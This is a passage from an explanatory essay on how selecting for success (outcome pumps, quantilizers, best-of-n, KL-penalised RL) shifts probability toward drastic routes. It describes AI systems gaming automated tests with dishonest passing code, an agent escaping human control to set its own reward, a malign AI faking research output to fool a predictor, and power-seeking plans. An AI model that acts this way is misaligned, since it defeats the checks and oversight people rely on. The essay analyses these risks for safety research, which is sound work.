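One reply to the objector's guess about small movements was that a tiny disturbance might just as easily corrupt the pump's sensor, make a firefighter decide to come sooner, or make the mother decide to jump, since small changes can have large effects in sensors and brains. The objector thought brains were too redundant for that. Someone answered that neurons are very small compared with the hole in a gas pipe needed for an explosion, and that nothing controls where the gas goes after it leaks. The objector had been thinking of something subtler than a hole, such as very local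 heating, but admitted to guessing.

A route's prior probability also depends on how many different disturbances would cause it, not only on their size, because their probabilities add up. Suppose one precise disturbance with a chance of 1 in 10^20 would ignite the gas, while any of a million different disturbances, each with a chance of 1 in 10^22, would make the mother jump. The jump is then 10,000 times as probable as the ignition.

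Selecting for an escape does not in itself favour explosions, as Kwa says, but the probabilities the pump uses may differ from past rescue rates, as the objector says. Nobody in the discussion estimated the physical chances, which would be needed to settle what would happen in the burning building. One commenter concluded that if a machine draws from a bizarre distribution, the problem is more with the machine than with the wish, and the objector replied that physics itself is a bizarre distribution.

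### When the sensor is wrong

A corrupted sensor is a separate route. The pump can condition only on what its sensor reports about the mother's position, so a false report ends the resetting just as a real escape does.

Write t for the target's default probability and f for the false-alarm rate, which is the chance that the sensor reports success in a run where the target did not occur. If the sensor never misses a real success, then

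share of reports that are false = f × (1 − t) / (f × (1 − t) + t)

Suppose the target has a probability of 1 in 1,000,000 and the false-alarm rate is 1 in 10,000. In 100 million runs there are 100 real successes and about 10,000 false reports, so 99% of the reported successes are false. Real and false reports are about equally common when the target is as probable as a false alarm.

A second sensor helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first one's, because both must then fail in the same run, but it helps much less if a single cause can make both fail at once. The last column below is for the case where hot smoke makes both fail in one run in 100,000.

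| Target's default probability | False reports with one sensor | With two independent sensors | With two sensors and a shared fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 0.01% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 1% | 91% |
| 1 in 100,000,000 | 99.99% | 50% | 99.9% |

One commenter under the essay described a version of the pump that needs no time travel. An AI monitors sensor readings and, if they indicate that the condition has failed, sets off a bomb that destroys everything as far as light will ever travel. Any surviving observer finds either that the condition held or that the sensors or the AI wrongly indicated that it did. The commenter noted that the device becomes unreliable when the condition is about as improbable as such an error, and practically useless when the condition is much less probable.

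Yudkowsky's pump can also stop because its time machine breaks down. Suppose the machine breaks down once in a million runs and its one sensor has the false-alarm rate given above. If the target has a probability of one in a million, the user gets a false report 98% of the time, a real success 1% of the time and a breakdown 1% of the time. If the target's probability is one in a billion, a real success comes about once in 100,000 uses, and false reports still outnumber breakdowns by 100 to 1. An impossible request will therefore usually end in a breakdown only if the machine breaks down more often than its sensor gives a false alarm. A user standing outside the building would soon notice either fault, but one who relied on the sensor would notice only the breakdown.

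Breakdowns also limit how much the pump can raise the probability of a drastic route. If the sensor is perfect but the machine breaks down once in 1,000 runs, at least one run in 1,000 ends the resetting, so no route can become more than 1,000 times as likely as it was by default. In the sturdy building, an explosion puts the mother outside in only 9 runs per million, compared with 1,000 breakdowns per million. With the strongest locks, the user would see an explosion free her about 0.9% of the time instead of 99%. In the fires where no rescuer was on the way, even a machine that broke down only once in a million runs would break down about a million times for every explosion.

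### Borrowing the probabilities from people

A quantilizer can take its reference distribution from human behaviour, and a drastic route then starts with the probability that people would take it. That probability depends on which people the designer includes and how much of their situation the designer holds fixed.

A very good predictor of one person in one exact situation might give a single action a probability of 99.99%. An agent choosing from the top 1% would then take that action at least 99% of the time, however the actions were scored. The agent would be about as safe as the person, but would have almost nothing to choose from.

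A person often leaves a plan untried because they never thought of it, rather than because they judged it bad. A designer could therefore get a wider distribution of plans by varying what the person thinks of first. Sampling from many different people would widen it further, but would also include the rare clerk who would burn down a warehouse.

Whichever people the designer chooses, nobody can observe the probabilities of their actions directly. A machine has to learn them from examples, so its reference distribution is a prediction of what those people will do, and it includes the machine's uncertainty about situations the examples don't cover.

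### An imitator that can't rule things out

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, examine how this uncertainty affects the KL penalty. The penalty keeps a language model trained for reward close to its base model, which predicts human text. If the base model perfectly copied trustworthy people, the trained model could not do anything those people would never do.

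An imperfect copy gives a weaker guarantee, because KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first. Suppose trusted people never take a certain action but the predictor gives it a probability of 1%. The divergence of the people from the predictor is then about 0.014 bits, so the predictor is excellent by the usual measure of training. An agent that copies the predictor exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people, because the agent sometimes takes the action and the people never do.

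The main theorem is about an idealised imitator that considers every computer program that could describe the trusted people's behaviour. It gives each program a prior probability that halves with every extra bit of length, then updates on what the people do. This method is called Solomonoff induction, and no real computer can run it exactly.

Let E be an event that has never happened, such as the agent's first chance to email the White House. For any program in the mixture, there is a slightly longer one that behaves identically until E happens and then pursues reward as well as it can. The two have made the same predictions so far, so past data cannot favour either. If the extra code takes Δ bits, the imitator must assign a probability of at least 1 in 2^Δ to the trusted people becoming reward maximisers when E happens.

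The agent can simply adopt that behaviour. Write K(x) for the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies x. For any expected reward v below the best attainable according to the agent's model of the world, the theorem states that some policy earns more than v with

KL divergence < d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ) bits

Here U is what the agent maximises, ξ is the probability the mixture assigned to the history so far, and d is a constant that covers the code for searching through plans. The bound applies to everything the agent does from E onwards, however long that is, because the switch has to be specified only once.

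If the total comes to 30 bits, the imitator gives the switch a prior of at least about one in a billion. If an agent conditions the imitator on very high reward, and the switch reliably earns that reward, the switch becomes the most probable route once ordinary behaviour earns it less than about one time in a billion. This is the same crossover point as before, but the drastic route's prior now comes from the imitator's open-mindedness, so the route can have this prior even if the trusted people would never behave that way.

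The theorem is a safety problem if the highest reward requires something terrible. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that could get the maximum reward forever by escaping human control and setting the reward itself. They think it is plausible that only unsafe strategies of this kind would keep the reward near its maximum permanently.

Cohen and colleagues call d small but give no number for it. Even 100 characters of ordinary computer code take up 800 bits, and a prior of 1 in 2^800 would need an enormous amount of selection to matter. But a designer who allows a divergence of 0.1 bits per token has allowed 800 bits after 8,000 tokens. For this reason, they advise developers to limit the total divergence over an agent's lifetime, not just the average per token.

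More training data helps little. It makes some events familiar, so the events that remain unprecedented take longer to describe. However, the paper proves that the shortest description of an unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. The agent's millionth and billionth actions, for example, are each unprecedented when they happen, and both take few symbols to specify. An agent can also behave normally and save its allowance until such an event occurs.

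Cohen and colleagues still prefer KL divergence to another common measure, total variation distance, which depends on how much probability moves between actions. When they limit that distance instead, only the actions that are best for reward become more likely, even if the agent starts from a perfect copy of the trusted people. A limit on KL divergence at least ensures that any action that starts with zero probability stays at zero.

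### A teacher who says nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested whether anything similar happens in practice by training agents based on Mixtral, an open language model. Each agent wrote the teacher's side of a 256-token conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. A second program rated how positive each student reply sounded on a scale from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that rating as a reward.

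With the usual fixed penalty per token, agents either ignored the penalty once they had found a strategy with high reward, or never learned anything. The researchers therefore gave each agent a total allowance of divergence for the whole conversation, either 10 or 20 nats (about 14 or 29 bits). They trained three agents with the larger allowance and four with the smaller, and discarded one of the four because it got much less reward than the others.

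The agents learned to send empty messages as the teacher. The student tended to send an empty reply, which counted as neutral and earned 0.5. The agents used most of their allowance on the first few empty messages. After that, Mixtral predicted that the silence would continue, so continuing it used very little of the allowance. Agents with 20 nats also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more rewards into the same number of tokens.

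The researchers then asked another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, to compare pairs of transcripts.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Mixtral against the 10-nat agents | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| Untrained Mixtral against the 20-nat agents | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| 10-nat agents against 20-nat agents | 10-nat, 82.3% | 10-nat, 85.7% |

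Doubling the length of the conversations without raising the allowance lowered the divergence per token, but empty messages were about as frequent as before with an allowance of 10 nats and more frequent with 20.

Cohen and colleagues also argue that the agents' behavior had diverged more from real conversations than from Mixtral's behavior. An allowance of 10 nats lets an agent do something with certainty if Mixtral does it once in about 22,000 conversations. They doubt that even one in 22,000 of the conversations collected for training has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you."

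This comparison is rough because the 10-nat agents managed to stay silent only some of the time. If an agent shows a pattern in only half of its conversations, that pattern alone proves a divergence above 10 nats only if it occurs in fewer than about one in two billion real conversations, and nobody measured how often it does.

The experiment shows an agent using a small allowance to push an imitator into simple behaviour that then continues almost by itself. It does not test the theory's claim that behaviour is simple because it earns nearly the most reward. Silence was probably the best strategy here, but it would have been simple anyway. In the abstract of the 2025 conference version, the researchers still call the systems of the time too weak to show the predicted failure exactly.

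### Letting the imitator ask for help

The proposed remedy is an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible model of the person assigns to it.

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 70% | 60% | 65% | 60% |
| Phone the owner | 30% | 40% | 34% | 30% |
| Burn the warehouse | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |

The lowest figures add up to 90%, and the imitator asks a person for help the remaining 10% of the time. If the models were equally plausible, an ordinary Bayesian imitator would average them and give the fire a probability of about 0.3%, which an agent could exploit. Under the new rule, the fire gets zero probability if any plausible model gives it zero. Designers can make the set of plausible models as likely as they wish to include the true one by keeping more models. If the set does include it, an agent that stays within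 a given divergence of this imitator is guaranteed to stay within the same divergence of the real person.

The requests for help become rare over time, but nobody knows how to compute this imitator efficiently, even approximately. Cohen and colleagues also concede that it could limit how far an agent surpasses people.

Readers discussed that limit in the comments on the LessWrong post *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, which summarises the paper. One wrote that the plan works until someone wants an AI to do something they could not do themselves. Another replied that if past rewards are a good guide to a new situation, past behaviour probably is too. The first reader thought rewards carry over further to new situations, because a person could sensibly reward an AI for curing malaria even if it took some steps that the person would never have taken.

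Another commenter compared the silent teacher to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a program. They suggested applying the KL penalty at several scales, for example to a summary of the conversation as well as to each token, because a summary of a silent lesson would look strange. Nobody in the discussion tested the idea.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses uncertainty about new situations to make an agent cautious. Real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but the agent starts out believing that they could fall as low as a large negative number, −L. After a long run of good rewards, it has little more to gain and a lot to lose. When something unprecedented happens, it cannot rule out a reward of −L, for the same reason that the Bayesian imitator could not rule out a sudden change in people's behaviour.

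The agent hands control to a trusted mentor whenever the best future reward it expects, averaged over time, is −1 or less. If L is 1,000 and the agent otherwise expects a reward of 1, a 0.2% chance of receiving −1,000 from then on is enough to make it hand over control. It also follows a mentor at random times to learn strategies it would not have tried, and does so less and less often.

Unlike the agents in the earlier paper, this one does not have to stay close to human behaviour, and it maximises expected reward almost all the time. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that it eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor at almost every step. They also prove that if an event is simple enough to describe, the agent's own optimising will not cause it before a mentor has. This guarantee does not cover harmful events that take a long description. It also depends on the mentors' behaviour,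 because it stops covering an event once one of them has caused it.

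## Why the surviving routes are often destructive, and what exclusions do

Bayes' rule gives the probability of each route once the target has occurred, but not how often that route does damage when it succeeds.

### The probability of harm

Call that frequency the route's *harm rate*. If the routes don't overlap and cover every possibility, then

P(harm | target) = sum over routes of (posterior share × harm rate when the route succeeds)

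The table applies this to the million fires, with made-up harm rates for serious injury to the mother.

| Route | Successes | Harm rate | Harmful successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rescuer goes in for her | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
| She gets out alone | 901 | 20% | 180 |
| The gas main explodes | 99 | 100% | 99 |
| Total | 3,000 | 16% | 479 |

Explosions account for about a fifth of the injuries here, and ordinary escapes for the rest. If ordinary escapes succeed a hundred times less often, the probability of injury rises from 16% to about 80%.

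Only successful runs enter the sum, so the wording of the target determines which harmful runs are counted. Suppose the mother climbs down knotted sheets, and half the time a knot slips and she falls to the pavement. If the target is that she is outside, the falls count as successes and the route's harm rate is 50%. Changing the target to require that she walks across the street excludes the falls.

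The same sum gives the probability of anything else the target doesn't specify. Yudkowsky lists things his user never mentioned, such as whether the mother suffers burns, whether the family dog dies fetching a fireman, and whether every copy of a Bach fugue disappears. These outcomes depend on the route, but a feature the route doesn't affect keeps its default probability, as the fugue's survival does in a gas explosion. A drastic route is therefore destructive only if it disturbs something people value.

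### Obstacles that protect something

A rare target usually has an obstacle in its way, and a reliable route has to get past it. The obstacle is often useful, like the walls that keep the mother in but also hold up the roof. In Kwa's brick game, the obstacle is a person, the clumsy operator. If someone asks for a bank vault to be open at midnight, the obstacles are locks and guards meant to prevent that.

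Other obstacles protect nobody, such as a jammed door that an unusually strong rescuer can break down, damaging only the door. Suppose such a rescuer is in the street during one fire in 20,000 and gets the mother out of the sturdy building four times in five. With the strongest locks, a billion runs then include 40,000 of these rescues and 9,000 explosions, so the rescuer accounts for about 81% of the successes. Ignorance can also be an obstacle. A chemist who discovers a cheap cure by chance has taken a rare and very reliable route to ending a disease, and may have harmed no one. Overriding an obstacle therefore suggests harm mainly when the obstacle is a safeguard or somebody's refusal.

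### Power that serves many ends

An explosion can free the mother, empty the warehouse or remove a tree stump. The gentle routes differ from request to request, but the explosion is common to all of them, so a user who made many such requests would see explosions repeatedly. This doesn't make an explosion a more likely route for any single request. An explosion can also move a piano into the street but can't tune it, because explosions are much better at scattering things than at assembling them.

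Knowledge and resources are more versatile. In MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Rob Bensinger imagines drawing a random plan from all the plans anyone could write down, with shorter plans more likely. We know only that the plan would achieve something extremely hard, such as software that runs a fast emulation of a human brain. He argues that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone. Succeeding at such a task usually takes enough knowledge and technology to do many other dangerous things, and a plan is more likely to work if it also gathers resources and removes threats. Killing people can do both, because their bodies are made of usable matter and they could build a rival machine. Bensinger grants that some successful plans are safe but thinks the vast majority are not.

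A reader commenting under *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* on LessWrong didn't see why lethal plans would dominate if one keeps only the plans that succeed. Whether they do depends on how much longer a plan becomes when it includes seizing power. If every extra bit of length halves a plan's prior, 30 extra bits make it about a billion times less likely, so the added steps must make success about a billion times more likely to compensate. When the plain plan already works one time in 1,000, no addition can make success more than 1,000 times more likely, so adding more than about 10 bits leaves a plan with a smaller posterior share than the plain one. When the plain plan works one time in 10^15, a 30-bit addition that makes success likely more than compensates for its length. Bensinger's conclusion is therefore more plausible for very hard tasks, or if a power grab can be specified briefly,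 but he estimates neither the plain plan's chance of success nor the extra length.

Another reader pointed out that people would ask a predictor how a human would do the task, and that the plans it would predict are "clearly a very different set" from all the plans that would work. Bensinger argues that training on human data doesn't produce something like a human with a little noise added. They disagree about the reference distribution, and pointing out that power is useful can't settle the disagreement.

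### Plans nobody thinks of

Yudkowsky writes that asking for the mother to be out of the building sounds safe because "you don't even consider the plans that you assign extreme negative values." In his example from biology, some early biologists expected that selecting groups of animals for small populations would lead individuals to breed less. When researchers enforced such selection in the laboratory, the result was cannibalism, especially of immature females. He says the biologists had thought only of the solutions they would have used themselves.

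Suppose there are ten good routes and ten bad ones, all equally likely. The user thinks of eight good routes and two bad ones, and forbids those two. Eight of the remaining 18 routes are bad, so the probability of harm falls from 50% to 44%. But the user expects no harm, because they can picture only the eight good routes. A lack of imagination explains why the request still allows harmful routes and why they come as a surprise. It doesn't make harmful routes common, and it hides good routes too, since few people would think of a helicopter crew on a training flight.

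### What an exclusion does

Suppose one destructive route accounts for 90% of the successes, another destructive route for 8%, and a benign route for 2%. Forbidding the first route makes the requested event ten times rarer. The other destructive route then accounts for 80% of the remaining successes, and the benign route for 20%.

The general rule follows from the definition of conditioning. The new target is that the old one occurs without the forbidden route. If that route held a share e, then

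new default probability of the target = old default probability × (1 − e)

Each remaining route produces exactly as many successes as before, out of a smaller total, so

new share of a remaining route = old share / (1 − e)

All the remaining shares grow by the same factor, and the odds between them don't change.

Write H for the probability of harm before the exclusion and h for the forbidden route's harm rate. Afterwards,

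new probability of harm = (H − e × h) / (1 − e)

This is lower than H only if h exceeds H. An exclusion helps when the forbidden route is worse than average, and otherwise it can backfire. In the example of the million fires, if the user forbids rescues because one in ten leaves the mother injured, her probability of injury rises from 16% to 28%.

Even well-chosen exclusions can seem useless for a long time. In the next example, routes A, B and C are all destructive.

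| Forbidden | A | B | C | Benign | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 9% | 0.9% | 0.1% | as before |
| A | – | 90% | 9% | 1% | 10 times rarer |
| A and B | – | – | 90% | 10% | 100 times rarer |
| A, B and C | – | – | – | 100% | 1,000 times rarer |

Two correct exclusions lower the probability of harm only from 99.9% to 90%, and the third lowers it to zero. If there were also an unlisted destructive route with an initial probability of 0.01%, its probability would rise to about 9% after all three exclusions.

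### Near misses

An exclusion has to be defined, and some harmful runs may fall just outside the definition. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes an AI whose goal is human happiness. Its programmers penalise giving people heroin, so it turns to cocaine. They ban more drugs, and it considers inventing a new one, then paying humans to administer heroin, then advertising heroin. Once the AI is too capable for anyone to edit, it finds a way to make human brains produce their own opiates. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes the substitute strategy as "very similar in form, and maybe just as dangerous."

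According to Arbital, this pattern should appear when a system searches for anything that meets its criterion, the domain is too rich for people to describe every neighbouring option, and the system has no exact definition of what people value there. A ban on the centre square in noughts and crosses has no loophole, because anyone can check all nine squares. People can show the pattern too. When a law bans a profitable practice, those who expect no penalty for following its wording but not its purpose often switch to a practice that barely complies.

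Conditioning favours near misses less than maximising does. In the example with shares of 90%, 8% and 2%, suppose the ban fails to exclude one in ten of the largest route's successes. These near misses then hold 47% of the remaining probability, and the benign route holds about 11%. If the ban fails to exclude only one in 1,000, the near misses hold less than 1%. A maximiser could still choose a near miss that the ban fails to exclude only one time in a billion, provided it could bring one about and nothing else scored higher.

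A commenter named Paul thought people were unlikely to build a system that maximises one thing and relies on improvised penalties to avoid bad solutions, because the approach "looks totally doomed." He took the problem as evidence against building systems that pursue explicitly defined goals. The article recommends listing approved strategies instead of forbidden ones, which blocks destructive routes that nobody foresaw but also rules out unforeseen good ones.

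### The second accident

After the explosion, Yudkowsky's user forbids outcomes that scatter the building's materials, and the mother falls from a window. If explosions originally had 90% of the probability, fatal falls 8% and safe rescues 2%, excluding explosions would make a fatal fall 80% likely. The exclusion doesn't change the four-to-one odds of a fatal fall over a safe rescue, and those odds don't depend on how likely the explosion was.

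The second accident therefore follows only if we also assume that falls are more common than rescues among escapes without an explosion. That assumption doesn't hold for the million fires, where forbidding explosions leaves 2,901 successes, of which 2,000 are rescues, and the probability of injury drops from 16% to 13%.

The assumption is harder to meet because the pump grades outcomes by distance. On the scale used earlier, a run becomes ten times likelier to survive for every 20 metres between the mother and the building's centre. A run in which a rescuer carries her 50 metres from the centre is therefore 100 times likelier to survive than one in which a fall leaves her 10 metres from it, so falls would have to be over 100 times as common as rescues by default. They might be if the pump measured her position within seconds, before any rescuer could reach her.

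Yudkowsky's wider point doesn't depend on this particular accident. He compares the growing list of patches to "a giant lookup table" of the user's judgements about every possible path. His parody of a careful wish also rules out the walls crumbling so that the building no longer has boundaries, and someone carrying out the body after the fire is out.

### Asking for safety directly

The user could instead ask for the mother to be outside and unharmed. In the example with shares of 90%, 8% and 2%, this keeps only the benign successes and makes the target 50 times rarer. It also excludes harmful routes that nobody listed, provided the machine can detect harm. One commenter under Yudkowsky's essay argued that anyone who can rigorously define safety has already solved the safety problem.

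A bad outcome can pass an indirect check, as happened with the Regret Button when the beam fell. Hubinger and colleagues describe the same limit for predictive models, which people can condition on observations but not on the underlying facts.

Suppose a check passes every benign outcome and 1% of the harmful ones. If 98% of successful outcomes were harmful before the check, about 33% are harmful after it. If 99.99% were harmful before the check, about 99% are harmful after it.

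Hubinger and colleagues consider conditioning on worlds with better coordination between AI developers, more testing or safer methods. They warn that each added condition makes the full set of conditions less probable, which raises the relative probability that a malign superintelligence faked the evidence. They think a lot of conditioning could still be possible before that becomes the most probable explanation.

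Each condition multiplies the odds of one route over another by the share of the first route's successes that meet it, divided by the share of the second's. In the table below, a condition might be a signed statement from an inspector, which half of the benign successes have, along with 1% of the visibly harmful ones and all of the faked ones. The conditions are independent within each route.

| Conditions added | Benign | Visibly harmful | Faked |
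|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 90% | 1% |
| 1 | 70% | 14% | 16% |
| 2 | 69% | 0.3% | 31% |
| 3 | 53% | under 0.01% | 47% |
| 4 | 36% | under 0.01% | 64% |

One condition does nearly all the good. By the third, the visibly harmful runs have almost gone, and further conditions mostly remove benign successes.

### Making ordinary success more likely

Another option is to change the odds before conditioning. In the example with routes at 90%, 8% and 2%, suppose someone puts a ladder under the mother's window before turning on the pump, which makes safe escapes 100 times as common. The benign share rises to 67%, the same as with the check that passes 1% of harmful outcomes. But the ladder makes the target about three times as common, whereas the check makes it about 34 times rarer. This difference matters if there is another harmful route that nobody has noticed. Suppose its successes were initially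 one-thousandth as common as those of all the other routes combined, and always passed the check. That route would then have about 3% of the probability with the check and 0.03% with the ladder.

In one proposal for AI systems that works on this principle, the designer asks for a single paperclip, gives no credit for more, and provides robot arms and simple machinery for melting steel. People can see that the task is feasible with this equipment, so at least one safe plan should succeed, and probably many similar ones. The proposal depends on people foreseeing a safe plan, which is much harder when nobody knows how to do the task.

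A weaker target has a similar effect to the ladder. Hubinger and colleagues suggest listing increasingly improbable requests, measuring how the model's answers improve along the list, and stopping when they no longer do, because harder requests would then add danger without improving the answers. They accept that this method can't produce everything, because if a request is for something no human society could make, the model will almost certainly predict an AI as its author.

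A longer deadline also gives ordinary routes more chances. In the invented fire example, extending the deadline from three minutes to 20 cut the explosions' share from 23% to 0.6%. But harmful routes get more time too. Hubinger and colleagues note that a predictor that forecasts only a short way ahead is less likely to predict that someone has built a dangerous AI in the meantime, but also less likely to predict that humans have finished the work.

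In this made-up case, the best deadline lies in between. If a malign AI exists, it always produces the requested text. The human figures are for worlds without a malign AI.

| Years allowed | Humans succeed | A malign AI exists | The AI's posterior share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 91% |
| 5 | 1% | 1% | about 50% |
| 20 | 20% | 30% | about 68% |

### Dividing the work

Suppose a project has ten independent parts, and people have a 1 in 100 chance of finishing each part in the time allowed. The prior probability of a malign AI that could fake any of them is 1 in 10,000. If a user requests the whole project at once, people have only a 1 in 10^20 chance of finishing it, so a finished project almost certainly came from the AI. If the user requests each part separately, the probability that a finished part came from the AI is about 1% each time.

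Hubinger and colleagues recommend such parallel requests for work that people can divide, but the risk still adds up. If the ten answers are independent, the chance that at least one comes from the AI is about 10%. If the predictor already knows whether such AIs are likely and only its users are unsure, then either all the answers come from such an AI or none do, and asking more often adds no risk. Users could also take a majority vote among several answers, but this helps only if a single malign answer can't do catastrophic damage.

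The parts must stay separate, because if the user feeds the finished parts back in and asks for the next one, the prediction is conditioned on all of them existing. Each additional part multiplies the odds of the AI explanation by 100, so its probability rises from 1% with one part to 50% with two and 99% with three. Hubinger and colleagues observe that a year's research appearing overnight is less likely than the same research appearing over a year. They add that the compounding eventually stops, because the predictor correctly predicts that a model like itself wrote the text. That is also dangerous, since it may not predict that such a model is aligned.

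Real progress has the opposite effect. If researchers complete nine parts themselves and the predictor has good evidence of how they did it, those parts no longer make the human explanation less likely. When they then request the tenth, the AI explanation's share of the probability is about 1% again. Hubinger and colleagues similarly argue that the more research people do now on conditioning predictors safely, the more likely a predictor is to expect them to succeed, and the safer it becomes to ask for the rest.

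Suppose the rescuers in the three-minute fire complete a stage in the first minute, before the user turns on the pump. Explosions then account for about 2% of the successes from that point, compared with 23% from the start.

A finished step resets the baseline in this way only if it has really happened and the predictor has good reason to believe an ordinary route produced it. If researchers publish a model's output under their own names, the next predictor still has the same sudden progress to explain. A reset also doesn't undo harm that builds up from one step to the next, as it did with the traders who kept doubling their stake.

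## How far trained AI systems behave this way

Developers select language models for success in several ways, only some of which amount to conditioning. In a coding task graded by automated tests, for example, the base model supplies the reference distribution and the target is a pass. Some passes are honest, meaning the code does what the task asked, while others are dishonest, meaning the code satisfies the tests without doing the task, perhaps by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected answers. Exact conditioning would keep the two kinds in the same proportion as among the base model's passes.

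### Drawing answers until one passes

One method samples answers from the base model until one passes the checker. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes this filtering as the simplest way to steer a language model without retraining it. This is rejection sampling, so it conditions exactly on the code passing the checker, rather than on the code being right.

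Suppose that on a hard task, one in 10,000 of the base model's answers passes dishonestly and one in 100,000 passes honestly, so 91% of its passes are dishonest. Allowing more attempts doesn't change that share, but it makes a pass more likely. A single answer has a 0.01% chance of being a dishonest pass, while a developer who allows up to 10,000 attempts has a 61% chance of ending up with one.

### Keeping the best of n

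Best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, is close to choosing from the top 1/n. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) gives the exact change in probability. If no two answers tie, an answer that scores higher than a fraction u of the base model's answers becomes

n × u^(n − 1)

times as likely. This factor never exceeds n, which is also the limit for a quantilizer that picks from the top 1/n.

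Best-of-n has no sharp cutoff, unlike sampling only from the top 1% of the base model's answers. With n = 100, the winner comes from the top 1% about 63% of the time and from the top 5% about 99% of the time. The KL divergence from the base model is log n − (n − 1)/n nats, which is 5.2 bits for n = 100. Sampling only from the top 1% would give 6.6 bits.

With a pass-or-fail checker, best-of-n is the same as filtering with a limit of n attempts. Passing outputs keep the relative frequencies they had in the base model. If the base model passes with probability p, the divergence from it never exceeds log₂(1/p) bits, however large n becomes. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows the true divergence levelling off in numerical examples.

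### Training with a penalty

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, by making outputs that earn reward more likely. Developers often add the KL penalty described earlier. Write p(y) for the base model's probability of an output y, q(y) for the trained model's probability, and r(y) for the reward. Training then looks for the q that maximises

average reward under q − β × KL(q, p)

where β sets the strength of the penalty, and KL(q, p) is the average of log(q(y)/p(y)) under q.

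To find the best q, define

q\*(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all outputs, so that the new probabilities add up to one. Rearranging gives r(y) = β × log(q\*(y)/p(y)) + β × log Z. If we substitute this for the reward, the terms containing p cancel and leave

objective = β × log Z − β × KL(q, q\*)

The first term doesn't depend on q. The divergence in the second term is zero when q equals q\* and positive otherwise, so q\* is the optimum.

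Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian inference, with the base model as the prior and exp(r(y)/β) as the evidence. They trace the idea to control as inference, a wider framework that Levine described. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof for an agent's whole sequence of states. But as with the rescue crew, training can't make chance events turn out well, so an agent in an unpredictable environment usually falls short of this optimum.

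If the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, training multiplies the probability of every pass by the same factor, exp(1/β)/Z, whether the pass is honest or not. Training therefore makes passes more common without changing the odds between any two of them. The table uses made-up tasks with β = 0.1.

| Honest passes, base model | Dishonest passes, base model | Pass rate after training | Dishonest share of passes, before and after | Dishonest share of all outputs after training |
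|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01% | 99.96% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 96% | 9% | 9% |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 71% | 91% | 64% |

The last column shows why a developer might think training had taught the model to cheat. On the hardest task, the share of outputs that are dishonest rises from one in 10,000 to nearly two in three, although the ratio of dishonest outputs to honest passes hasn't changed.

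Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works out the pass-or-fail case. As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the base model conditioned on passing, and its divergence from the base model approaches the negative log of the base model's pass probability, about 13 bits for the hardest task in the table. The same β also selects much more strongly on some tasks than on others. Reaching a 90% pass rate requires a β of about 0.23 if the base model passes 10% of the time and 0.45 if it passes half the time.

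All passes are treated equally only if the reward has just two values. Suppose a partly working honest program earns 0.5 and a dishonest one that satisfies every test earns 1. With β = 0.1, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of the dishonest program over the honest one by e^5, or about 148. Best-of-n reaches the optimum for a graded reward exactly only if the reward is proportional to log u, up to a constant. For other graded rewards, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) finds that ordinary best-of-n stays some way from the optimum unless n is large, about 50 in its example.

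### Where real training departs from the optimum

Without the penalty, the objective no longer has a single best solution. A model that always writes the same passing program gets the same reward as one that keeps the base model's full variety of passing programs. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) observes that the training signal depends only on whether outputs are correct, not on how the model spreads probability among the correct ones. According to *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026), unpenalised training is common for tasks that a program can check. Developers have been more interested in using the penalty for tasks without such a check, but some large-scale reasoning training uses it too.

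Unpenalised training can drift far from conditioning, as a small calculation shows. A toy model has three possible outputs, with one adjustable number for each. It starts with a 0.1% chance of an honest pass and a 0.01% chance of a dishonest pass, and otherwise fails. If training follows the exact gradient of the pass rate until 99% of outputs pass, the dishonest share of passes falls from 9% to about 0.04%. If the two passes swap starting probabilities, that share rises from 91% to about 99.96%. Conditioning would leave the share unchanged in both cases. With training, the crossover is still where the two passes start out equally likely, but the dishonest share changes much more abruptly around it.

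This also depends on how many programs can pass honestly. If the honest 0.1% is split among 20 programs at 0.005% each, the single dishonest program is more common than any of them. Its share of passes then rises from 9% to about 20%.

Several papers report that training reduces the variety of a model's outputs in practice. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) attributes this to two biases: correct outputs with a higher starting probability are more likely to be reinforced, and they gain more when they are, in proportion to that probability. The second bias is compatible with conditioning, which multiplies the probability of every correct output by the same factor. Multiplying 1% and 10% by five, for example, adds 4 and 40 percentage points. The first bias departs from conditioning, because training can't reward an output that never appears. A shortcut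 with a base probability of one in a million has only about a 10% chance of appearing in 100,000 training samples. If the task had no other way to pass, exact conditioning would still give that shortcut nearly all the probability.

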